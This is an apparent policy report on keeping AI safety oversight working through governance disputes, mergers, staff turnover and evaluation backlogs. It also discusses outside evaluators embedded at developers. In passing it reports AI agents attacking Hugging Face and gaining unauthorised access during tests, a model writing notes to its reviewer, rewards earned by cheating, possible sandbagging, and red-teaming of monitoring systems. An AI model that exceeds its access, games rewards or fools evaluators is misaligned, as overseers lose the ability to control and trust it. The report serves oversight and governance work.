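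OpenAI would find it harder to accept another Basel principle, that a chief risk officer should not run a business line or hold another senior management post. Mia Glaese probably would not qualify, because she is responsible for both research and safety. OpenAI could treat Saachi Jain, the head of safety, as the equivalent officer, but a chief risk officer also needs direct access to the board, and Jain reports to Glaese.

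A developer that adopts the rule has to define the protected job by its decision rights, because managers could otherwise keep the title and give the work to someone else. The rule also needs to cover resignations. Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI after a reorganisation changed his position, and a rule limited to dismissals would not have covered his departure. The board should have to approve changes to the job, and one of its members should interview anyone who resigns from it.

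Discussing the reasons with a supervisor would be the hardest part to copy, because AI developers have no equivalent of a banking supervisor that examines them continuously and can restrict their business. The EU's AI Office could hear the reasons in Europe, and California's attorney general already has a right to regular meetings with OpenAI. Neither has a banking supervisor's experience in judging whether a company's reasons are plausible.

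Publicity could make a board reluctant to remove a poor head of safety, or unfairly damage the person's reputation. The board can limit these harms by announcing the date, the successor and the interim arrangement while giving the detailed reasons only to the regulator. The remaining risks seem worth accepting for the protection that publicity provides, especially as reporters tend to find out about removals anyway.

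### When a secure committee cannot see or will not act

A committee with full formal powers can still be useless if nobody tells it what is happening. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, testified that directors "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed", Courthouse News reports. The 2025 agreement improves on this by giving the chair the same safety information as the company's directors, but he may still receive none if executives don't share it with them.

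The Hugging Face incident involved decisions that a monthly meeting could not have caught. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's account, reports that responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, shortly before the attack. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about any of this beforehand.

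The remedy is to require reports that don't pass through executives. For example, the developer could require the on-call team to notify the committee's chair within a day whenever a model crosses a security boundary, and again before anyone restarts the work. The director of evaluations could send her judgement on each model to the committee and the chief executive at the same time. An overseer who gets reports only after management has agreed on them will rarely learn that the evaluators disagreed.

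More information won't help part-time directors who have nobody to analyse it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to work on its grants. The nonprofit could probably get such staff if it asked, because the company must provide the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If they disagree, the nonprofit's board has the final word. A modest start would be two or three analysts whom the committee hires and only the committee can dismiss.

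It is less certain whether the board wants them. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". *OpenAI Report Card* reports that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not respond to a request for details about safeguards for the nonprofit's independence.

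The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second director outside the company's board. According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he serves on the Safety and Security Committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment gives the committee expertise and a member who has already criticised the company in public, but it does not give him a majority.

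A board can also fail when it is willing to act. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its undisputed power to dismiss Altman. Within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Verfassungsblog (2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Nearly all of the company's employees had also threatened to leave. Despite its legal authority, the board could not run the company without staff or investors. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was referring to this kind of weakness when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business.

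Kolter's testimony is a partial answer to Weissman. Employees and investors can accept a delayed model much more easily than the dismissal of a chief executive, and the committee appears to have delayed models twice without a fight. A committee that regularly asks for more evidence and sometimes delays a release also gets practice in using its power, and the company gets used to complying. If the committee's first intervention is to try to stop the most valuable launch of the year, executives will find it much easier to treat the committee as the problem.

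## Keeping oversight working through a merger or acquisition

A merger can remove protections that even a chief executive could not remove alone. The buyer may dissolve the board that could veto a release, or the company that promised the veto may cease to exist. The new owner also ends up with two safety frameworks, two sets of test software and two heads of safety. Buyers often promise investors that a merger will save money, and cutting duplicate posts is an obvious way to do that. Two people who test for biological danger look like duplicates on an organisation chart, even if each understands only her own company's models.

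Outsiders may also have relied on the old company's promises. Contracts and legal orders often remain binding after a sale, depending on how it is structured, but a voluntary safety framework may last only if the buyer chooses to keep it.

### BP, Amoco and the Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that made components for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. One instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a backup alarm failed. The liquid overflowed through safety valves into an old disposal drum whose stack opened straight into the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All of the dead were contractors working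 in or near temporary trailers, the nearest of which BP had placed 121 feet from the drum.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) attributes the disaster partly to how BP absorbed Amoco, which owned the refinery until their 1999 merger. At Amoco, a central group of specialists in preventing fires, explosions and leaks wrote company-wide standards and reported to a senior vice president. BP dismantled this structure, spread the work across its businesses and left some of the coordination to voluntary committees. It also stopped updating Amoco's engineering specifications, although the former Amoco refineries kept using them.

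One of the inherited standards might have prevented the explosion. It banned new disposal stacks that vented to the air and required refineries to convert old ones when they made major modifications. Amoco had failed to follow its own standard in 1997, when it replaced the drum with a similar one. BP adopted the standard, but in 2002 it passed up a chance to connect the drum to a flare, which would have burned off the escaping gas. The refinery manager wanted to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". BP no longer had a strong central group to insist that refineries follow the standard.

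After the merger, BP's chief executive told the business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of one refinery considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target, with savings on maintenance, inspection, training courses and fire drills. Its central training department eventually shrank from 28 people to eight. Three people died in accidents at the site in 2004. Late that year, BP asked the refinery to cut another 25% from its next budget. The refinery's leader won back less than half of that cut.

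The refinery also changed leaders often, with five plant managers between 2001 and 2003. For much of that period, its process safety staff reported to a department that also served four chemical plants. A few weeks before the explosion, consultants told the refinery's leaders that they had never seen leadership change so often in such a short time. Bad news did not always reach BP's senior executives either. A 2004 report to the chief executive praised safety improvements but left out the three deaths.

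BP's policy required managers to keep operations safe during organisational changes. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, they discussed the effects of these changes informally but generally did not use the formal review procedure. A formal review might have led them to ask who would enforce Amoco's standards once the central group had gone, although it would not have found the faulty level gauge.

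BP said it disagreed with parts of the report but did not elaborate (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). A spokesman had earlier said that BP's own investigation did not identify budget decisions as root causes (EHS Today, *CSB*). The merger wasn't the only cause, since the refinery's fixed costs had already fallen by 52% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco. BP took over a neglected plant and then cut further. The buyer of an AI developer could make the same mistake if it set a savings target before finding out whether the evaluators already had too few people or too little computing power.

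The US rules on chemical plants did not clearly require a safety review of a merger. OSHA (2009), the federal workplace safety regulator, told its inspectors that changes resulting from mergers, staffing decisions and budget revisions could require a review if they affected a hazardous process. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2013) wanted OSHA to write this into the regulation itself and rated OSHA's response unacceptable.

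### Twitter after October 2022

Twitter, now called X, was still bound by a federal order after it was sold, but many of the people responsible for complying with it left. In 2022 the company paid $150 million to settle allegations that it had used phone numbers and email addresses, collected for account security, to target advertisements. The order, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, also required the company to review the risks of new products before launch, control access to users' data and pay for regular outside assessments.

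Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, and on 4 November the company cut about half its staff. Within days, three senior officers resigned: Damien Kieran, in charge of privacy, Lea Kissner, in charge of information security, and Marianne Fogarty, in charge of compliance. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), they were the last members of the committee that adapted Twitter's policies to the order. Kissner testified that about half of the security safeguards no longer had an owner. Kieran testified that nobody was responsible for about 37% of the privacy safeguards.

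Musk took over supervision of the programme. When Seth Wilson, a security director, asked where to report incidents, Musk told him to "just go straight to me". Authority was therefore clear, but it belonged to the person pressing for fast launches. Kieran testified that the company did not follow its usual security and privacy review for Twitter Blue, a paid verification service. People used it to impersonate others, and the company suspended it the day after launch.

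Some safeguards kept working because people who understood them still worked at the company. In December, Musk reportedly told staff to give an outside journalist full access to Twitter's systems. Longtime security employees intervened, and the journalist had to work through staff instead.

The outside assessor, the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY), had agreed to start work at Twitter in January 2023. In December the company said it didn't have the resources to support the work. EY asked again at least once a week, and its main contact at the company changed six times in two months. In February Twitter offered a start date of 15 March, which EY feared was too late to examine every safeguard. EY also needed an executive to sign an attestation, a formal statement that the company had described its programme truthfully, and wasn't sure anyone left at the company could do so. EY resigned on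 27 February.

This account comes from the government's side of a dispute and relies heavily on former employees. Fortune (2023) reported that the company, renamed X Corp., asked a court in July 2023 to end the order, calling the FTC's investigation "tainted by bias". X Corp. cited testimony by David Roque, an EY partner, who felt that the FTC was trying to influence the assessment before it started. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that Roque had not given this as a reason for EY's resignation.

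In May 2026 the company asked the FTC itself to end the order. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) argues that the company that accepted the order "no longer exists", that everyone responsible for the original failures has left, and that compliance has cost nearly $17 million. It adds that a new assessor, FTI Consulting, found that X had maintained the required programme and found no material noncompliance. FTI's latest assessment covers May 2023 to May 2025, after EY had resigned, so both sides may be right about different periods.

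The FTC (2026) invited public comments on X Corp.'s petition until 2 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Federal Trade Commission closes public consultation on X Corp. petition*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC and its allies want the order to stay in force until it expires in 2042.

Any buyer can argue that it has created a different company. X Corp. has to persuade a regulator of this, but the buyer of an AI developer could use the same argument to drop a voluntary safety framework without asking anyone. SB 53 would still require a large developer to publish the change.

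### What Google and xAI announced

When Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind in April 2023, both already belonged to the same parent company. No leading developer had yet published a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the two teams had no published thresholds to reconcile. In its announcement, Google put Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, in charge of the combined lab but did not specify who would decide whether a model was safe to release.

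The December 2023 technical report on the lab's first Gemini models describes some of the process. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed assessments of the models' likely effects, and a group outside the development team ran separate tests. The report does not name the person who made the final decision. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, 13 months after the merger and only a month after Google announced that it was moving responsible-AI teams from its research division into the lab.

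When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee how it used the technology. Google never announced who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether the 2023 merger affected it.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, acquired X in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled all three, so there was little doubt that he made the final decisions, but it is less clear which rules he had to apply. In February 2025 xAI had published a draft safety framework and promised to revise it within three months, but it did not publish the revision until August. In the revision, xAI set limits on some test scores and said it intended to assign owners to the main risks, but did not name the owners. Neither merger announcement explained how the deal affected the framework or who could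 stop a model.

The companies may have settled these questions elsewhere. In September 2026 xAI was still listed under its own name as a signatory of the White House accord, which suggests that it was still making safety commitments separately from SpaceX. Anyone relying on xAI's framework should check which legal entity has adopted the current version, whether it covers models built by other parts of SpaceX, and who is now responsible for each risk.

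By contrast, Twitter's privacy order still applied to X Corp. after both deals. X Corp. cites its links with xAI as a reason to end the order, arguing that compliance takes engineers away from AI work.

### Which framework applies in the meantime

Until the merged company has written a single framework, it needs an interim rule for cases where the two old ones disagree.

Applying the buyer's framework to everything is the simplest choice, because every employee knows which framework applies and the buyer's staff already know how to use it. But a careless developer could then buy a careful one and immediately loosen the rules for the acquired models, without any new evidence that those models were safe.

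The company could instead keep each model under its original framework. Evaluators could then keep using tests they understand during the most confusing weeks, and their new results would stay comparable with earlier ones. The arrangement stops working once engineers from both companies train a model together or put one company's model into the other's product. A team with a risky project could also choose to run it in whichever lab had the looser rule.

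Under the third option, the stricter framework applies, so the merger cannot weaken a safeguard by accident. However, it is often hard to tell which framework is stricter. One may have a lower threshold for danger but require weaker protections above it. The company therefore has to compare them decision by decision and give any model that crosses either threshold the stronger of the two sets of protections.

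The stricter rule is probably best for anything new, including training runs, internal use and releases. Models already on the market can stay under their original framework for a short period while the company retests them. Withdrawing all of them on the first day would disrupt customers before anyone knew whether there was a problem. If a retest shows serious danger, the company should act without waiting for the period to end.

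### A model that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose a large developer buys a smaller one. Both use the same 50 hacking exercises, and both frameworks treat a model as dangerous if it completes at least 20% of them. The smaller company gives a model up to ten attempts at each exercise, while the buyer gives it one. A lawyer comparing the two frameworks could easily conclude that the thresholds are identical, even though a model is more likely to reach 20% when it gets ten attempts.

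| Method of counting | Smaller company's new model | Buyer's released model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (buyer's method) | 7 of 50, or 14% | 9 of 50, or 18% |
| Up to ten attempts (smaller company's method) | 16 of 50, or 32% | 18 of 50, or 36% |
| Ten attempts on 30 exercises, one on the other 20 (new joint method) | 13 of 50, or 26% | 15 of 50, or 30% |

The smaller company had planned to offer its new model only to vetted customers. Under the buyer's rule, the merged company could release it to everyone. Under the original-framework rule, the merged company would restrict the new model but keep selling the buyer's slightly more capable one without restrictions. Under the stricter rule, the new model would stay restricted, and the buyer would have 30 days to retest its own model.

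Evaluators from both companies then work out which method better reflects a real attack. In 30 of the exercises, the model looks for flaws in software that an attacker could copy and study privately. The attacker could fail many times unnoticed, so ten attempts make sense. The other 20 exercises simulate a break-in to a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the evaluators decide to allow one attempt.

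Both models are over the threshold under the joint method. The new one stays restricted, and the buyer has to limit hacking requests on a model it already sells. Product managers who foresee this will argue for the buyer's rule, so the companies should agree on the interim rule before signing the deal and before seeing the retest scores.

The smaller company's test might have been the poor one. If its exercises accidentally included the answers, a high score would prove little, and the evaluators should be able to correct the test. Someone who isn't responsible for the merger's savings or the next launch should approve any correction that lifts a restriction and record the reason.

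### Before signing, on the first day and after 90 days

In a merger, the company has to run the general check on a reorganisation, described earlier, on two organisations at once. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Change* (2024), a guide from a Californian county, includes mergers among the changes that can alter people's workloads and roles temporarily or permanently. The timetable below separates temporary arrangements, which have to work immediately, from permanent ones, which can wait until the company has evidence.

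| When | What to finish | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Compare thresholds, test methods and decision rights; list unresolved incidents and promises to outsiders; agree on the interim rule; name one holder and one deputy for each decision | The savings target already counts evaluators' posts |
| First day | Tell all staff who can approve and who can stop work; keep both on-call teams; give evaluators access to the systems they have to test; give each outside party a named contact | Two people claim the same approval, or a safeguard has no owner |
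| After 90 days | Adopt one framework and publish it; finish comparing the tests; check every promise; decide which duplicate posts to keep | The company extends the interim rule without a new end date |

The buyer may not get all the information it wants before signing. The two companies may still be competitors, and competition law limits how much sensitive information they can share and prevents the buyer from taking control early. A small group, including evaluators and outside lawyers, can compare test methods and results without passing them on to product staff. If the seller won't disclose enough, the buyer should treat its models as untested and budget for new evaluations.

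The merger agreement should also protect the evaluators' budget and jobs until the 90-day review. A buyer trying to justify the price it paid may object, but it won't yet know which jobs are duplicates. Twitter cut half its staff eight days after its sale, before anyone had reassigned the safeguards those employees ran. People can still resign, so from the first day every safeguard also needs a second person who can run it.

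A specific person should also be responsible for each promise the company has made to outsiders. A contract may guarantee an outside evaluator access to a system that the buyer plans to switch off, or a regulator may expect incident reports from an office that will close. For each promise, the company should record who is responsible, whether the other party has to agree to a change, and what happens if the original company ceases to exist. EY's experience suggests also giving every assessor a second contact.

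Ninety days is a compromise between allowing enough time to run both sets of tests on the same models and limiting the uncertainty for staff whose posts overlap. The company could easily train and release a model within that time, so the interim rule has to be good enough for a real launch decision. Budget cuts can also cause harm much later, as they did at Texas City, where the explosion came six years after the merger. After the 90-day review, the company should therefore compare the evaluators' staff, computing power and backlog with the pre-merger figures every year, before it approves the next budget.

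## Keeping knowledge and capacity through staff turnover and rapid growth

Resignations and fast hiring can weaken an evaluation team as badly as a merger can. But because people leave and join a few at a time, nobody schedules a check for damage. The team may even be growing while it gets worse at its job.

When evaluators leave, the company loses some of its knowledge of how the tests work and why the thresholds are where they are. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. His former colleagues can't learn from the framework itself which passages were compromises or which alternatives the drafters rejected.

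Staff turnover also ends working relationships. A researcher who has dealt with the same evaluator for two years knows that she rarely raises a false alarm, so he will stop a run when she asks. If she leaves, he may want to argue with her successor before stopping one. An outside evaluator who relied on her for access and explanations has to start again with somebody new.

A company can keep all its evaluators and still run short of time to evaluate each model because it trains more models. Hiring eventually eases this shortage, but at first makes it worse because experienced staff have to train the newcomers. It also does little to replace lost knowledge.

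### What research on turnover has found

Some of the best evidence comes from English hospitals, where researchers can link monthly payroll records to patients' deaths. In *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts*, Moscelli, Mello and colleagues (2024) used nine years of data from all 148 trusts that run England's general hospitals. They compared staff turnover in one month with deaths among patients admitted in the next.

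When nurse turnover rose by one standard deviation, or about 20 more nurses leaving an average trust with nearly 1,700, there were 35 more deaths within 30 days per 100,000 admissions, an increase of about 1.3% on the average of 2,690. When senior doctor turnover rose by one standard deviation, or about seven more doctors leaving, there were 14 more deaths per 100,000 admissions.

The researchers adjusted for how many nurses and doctors each trust employed, so a shortage of permanent staff probably doesn't explain the result. Lost knowledge and disrupted teamwork are more likely explanations. The researchers also compared each trust with itself within the same year, which largely rules out the explanation that badly run hospitals have both more departures and more deaths. Still, the study shows only an association, and something else that changed from month to month could have caused both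 the departures and the deaths.

The association appeared among emergency patients, with no clear effect for planned admissions, so departures may do most harm where staff have to respond to something unexpected. For senior doctors, the association was significant only in trusts where turnover was usually low, so a stable evaluation team shouldn't assume that it can cope easily with a departure.

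Studies of businesses in general found a much weaker relationship. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples and found an average correlation of −0.03 between turnover and performance, which means turnover accounts for less than 0.1% of the differences in performance. The relationship varied a lot, however, and was stronger in some industries. A later analysis of 159 studies, *Collective turnover*, also found a negative relationship, and a stronger one when managers left as well.

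These averages are a good reason not to treat every resignation as a crisis, but they are a poor guide to a team of five specialists in which only one understands the biological tests. A developer also cannot use the hospital figure as a forecast, because a trust that loses 20 nurses still has well over a thousand others who do similar work.

### Calculation: how much of a team is new after a year

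Suppose a team grows by a fraction *g* in a year, and a fraction *a* of the original staff leave. For every person at the start, there are 1 + *g* at the end, of whom 1 − *a* were there from the start. The rest are new, so new staff make up (*g* + *a*) / (1 + *g*) of the team.

A team of 50 that doubles while losing 20% of its original members ends the year with 40 original members and 60 new ones.

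| Growth in the year | Nobody leaves | 20% leave | 40% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% new | 20% new | 40% new |
| 50% | 33% new | 47% new | 60% new |
| 100% | 50% new | 60% new | 70% new |
| 200% | 67% new | 73% new | 80% new |

When a team doubles in size, keeping all the existing staff only reduces the share of newcomers from 60% to 50%. A manager worried about lost experience may therefore gain more from slowing hiring or improving training than from an expensive effort to prevent resignations.

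If each of the 60 newcomers needs four hours of help a week from an experienced colleague, the 40 people who remain will spend 240 hours a week on training, or six hours each. The team has doubled in size but has lost the equivalent of six experienced full-time staff to training, in addition to the ten who left.

The rates in the table are illustrative, but long-serving staff do seem to be scarce at OpenAI. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). If a company doubled in size and lost 20% of its existing staff every year, about 4% of its employees would have been there that long.

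### Calculation: whether anyone with the authority is left

A decision right still has a holder after a year of departures if at least one of its original holders stays. Suppose each holder has a 30% chance of leaving that year, independently of the others. With *k* holders, the chance that all of them leave is 0.3<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one stays is 1 − 0.3<sup>*k*</sup>. This is 70% for one holder, 91% for two and 97.3% for three.

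These figures are too reassuring because a reorganisation can remove several people at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a reorganisation that moves or drives out every holder. Each person's overall chance of leaving stays at 30% if, when the reorganisation doesn't happen, each has a 22.2% chance of leaving independently of the others.

| Number of holders | At least one remains, if they leave independently | At least one remains, with a 10% chance of losing all at once |
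|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 89.0% |

With three holders, the risk of having nobody left is now 11%, about four times as high as before. Adding more holders can't raise the chance of keeping at least one above 90%, because the reorganisation would remove them all.

OpenAI's recent history fits the second model better. Three of its senior safety figures left or announced their departure within a month of the July reorganisation. The Irish Times reported in February that several senior staff, including the model policy researcher Andrea Vallone, had left as the company changed strategy and reorganised its teams (*OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026). *Collective turnover* also presents evidence that departures are contagious. Dismissals can also remove several people who know about the same incident. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy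 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

A developer should therefore assign a decision right to people who are unlikely to leave for the same reason. Two people in different departments with different managers probably protect the right better than three people in one team.

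### Less time for each model

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI sometimes gave evaluators less than a week to test a new model. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quotes a current tester calling the change reckless. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter and that the tests had become less thorough.

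Johannes Heidecke, who then ran OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. That could be true even if the testers were right about the dates. Evaluators had to invent many of the tests for GPT-4, whereas a later team with finished software could run far more trials in a week. But an expert who finds a strange result still needs time to think about it, try another approach and ask a colleague. Automation may have made the repeatable tests quicker while the shorter schedule left too little time for the slower studies.

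The most useful figures for 2026 models concern Astra. OpenAI concluded after only a few days of evaluations that the model might be Critical, and SecureBio had four business days for its outside tests. Neither figure includes how many people worked on the tests or how many hours they spent. A developer could make the comparison much easier by publishing, for each model, the hours its evaluators worked and the time between their receiving the final version and the decision to release it.

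Robinson complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The August pauses support this answer, at least for models that OpenAI is worried about. They don't show whether evaluators have enough time for an ordinary launch, where an unexpected danger would first appear.

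### Anthropic's backlog and its 150 engineers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company ran out of review capacity. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments, the sets of tasks in which a model earns rewards, faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person still had to rule on each one, and defects accumulated faster than staff could fix them.

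Anthropic responded in April by freezing all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before further use. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Real defects had therefore gone unnoticed, and the company could find them only once it stopped adding to the review backlog.

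In early April, Anthropic also began a security drive that took priority over other work, including research. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The company disclosed the transfer on 31 August.

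A developer can evidently find a lot of capacity quickly when its leaders want to. But Anthropic concedes that the drive missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests, after they were mistakenly left connected to the internet in a partner's environment. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes as they ran, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

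Borrowed engineers are good at general engineering, such as closing network connections or removing old accounts, but they can't replace someone who knows when a biological test is misleading. A developer that plans to borrow staff in an emergency should decide beforehand which evaluation tasks a newcomer can do after a day's training, and keep the experienced evaluators for the rest.

### Remedies and what they cost

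The easiest remedy is to record the reasons for each threshold. Two pages can cover the supporting evidence, the alternatives staff rejected, who disagreed, and what finding would justify a change. Writing them might take a day. Legal risk is a bigger obstacle than the time, because a frank record of doubts could end up in court, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI will probably make lawyers at every developer more cautious.

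Busy people also skip paperwork. *Association between nurse turnover and missed nursing care in acute care hospitals* (Bae, 2025) reports a survey of 264 South Korean nurses in units that had lost an average of about 15% of their nurses in six months. Full documentation was one of seven tasks with a missed rate of 30% or more. A small survey can't establish why nurses missed it, but it would be unwise to rely on evaluators to write good notes in the last week before a launch. The company can refuse to adopt a new threshold until the record exists.

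Written instructions are often incomplete in ways their author can't see. A second evaluator can find the gaps by rerunning a test on an old model from the instructions alone. Suppose the original score was 18 of 50 tasks and she gets 11. Her colleague may have always restarted a run when the software crashed, and never thought to write that down. Doing this twice a year for each important test takes some computing power and a few days of work, and the company has to keep the old models available.

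An overlapping handover is meant to teach a successor how to judge ambiguous results, which a rerun won't do. The successor first watches the departing evaluator complete a real evaluation, then leads the next one while the other watches. The company pays two people for one job for perhaps a month. It may not get that month, because some people resign in anger, and companies usually cut off dismissed employees' access the same day. It is safer to have a second person take part in every important evaluation, even when nobody plans to leave.

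Deputies need the same practice. If a deputy has never made the decision, she may hesitate during an incident, and colleagues may ignore her. She could make every fourth decision while the usual holder is available to advise. Some decisions will then take longer, and she will make mistakes that the holder would have avoided.

Retention payments can keep an evaluator long enough for a handover. A cash bonus for staying until a successor has led two evaluations is better than one tied to a launch, because a launch bonus gives the evaluator a reason to want the launch to go ahead. Payments to a team should fall due on different dates, or several people may leave at once. The payments are expensive and can keep people who have stopped caring about the work. They also don't help when an evaluator leaves because she thinks the company is careless.

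### A limit on launches

If a developer has too few staff hours to test the models it plans to launch, it can hire, test less or launch less. Hiring is too slow for a launch next month, so the company will usually test less unless a rule prevents it.

Suppose a team has 12 evaluators, each with 25 hours a week for testing after meetings and training, for a total of 300 hours a week. If a full evaluation of a major new model takes 900 hours, the team can complete one every three weeks. If product managers want three launches in six weeks, the evaluations would take 2,700 hours, but the team has only 1,800, so one launch has to wait.

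The company should set the 900 hours before anyone draws up the launch calendar, because otherwise executives will be tempted to decide that 600 is enough. Any reduction should require approval from someone outside research and product. The company should also count a newcomer at perhaps half the normal hours until she has successfully rerun a test, or it could raise its limit just by hiring. Minor updates can have a smaller allowance, and urgent security fixes should be exempt.

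The limit could cost a great deal of revenue if a competitor launches first, and it would delay some models that turn out to be harmless. However, product managers seldom have a reason today to argue for a larger evaluation budget, and the limit gives them one. Anthropic's freeze on training environments shows that a leading developer can accept a stop of about a month when review falls behind, although that freeze came after a backlog had formed, and a limit is meant to prevent one.

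### What automation saves, and who still has to understand it

Automated evaluation saves the most time on work that evaluators repeat. Software can run a thousand trials overnight, use the same scoring rule each time and start again whenever researchers change the model. OpenAI's 2025 framework depends on automated evaluation to keep up with frequent releases. Automation also preserves some knowledge, since the exact procedure is in the code.

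The remaining human work can be large. If a monitor checks 10,000 training environments and flags 10% of them, and a person needs half an hour for each flag, the review takes 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks for one full-time employee. Reviewers under that pressure may dismiss flags too easily. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissal. A second person could also recheck a small random sample of dismissed flags and of cases the monitor never flagged.

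Recognising some problems takes someone who understands the training. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Staff traced this to other training environments whose instructions did mention one. The company returned to an earlier version of the model, discarding three days of training. A monitor might catch the notes, but a manager who saw only a good test score would have had no reason to discard that work.

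For every automated test, at least two people should therefore be able to explain what counts as a failure, investigate a surprising score and repair the software. They should also do part of the test by hand every few months, since otherwise the team will gradually fill with people who have only ever seen the results. Someone also has to know how a model could fool the test, because Astra could underperform in an evaluation without anyone noticing. If the last person who can do these things leaves, the test may keep producing scores every night, but the company should treat them as unverified until someone else has learned how the test works.

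## Setting terms for outside evaluators who work inside the company

A developer that loses its own evaluators may still have outside evaluators working inside the company who understand its models. Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting them in 2026. The terms an embedded evaluator's employer and the developer agreed before a reorganisation largely determine whether she can finish an assessment afterwards.

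### From the first pilots to the current agreements

The first embedded assessments were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

METR then worked at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, from 21 July to 11 August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed at the start that the two groups could describe the general scope and terms of their work. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, although the two sides worked out wording to describe what was missing. The evaluators had six days on site. They couldn't query the model involved or get infrastructure data directly,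 and the volume of material led them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their findings concerned how OpenAI's agents had behaved and cooperated during the attack. The investigation overlapped with OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety teams, but the overlap alone doesn't show that one affected the other.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They were to check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day.

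Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture's AI business Faculty. Faculty was to attack the models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, but Anthropic said the exact details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access.

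OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators, citing the White House accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

| Evaluator | Staff and duration | What they examine | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
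| Faculty at Anthropic | Still open in September | Models' behaviour, safeguards and the company's safety practices | Anthropic |
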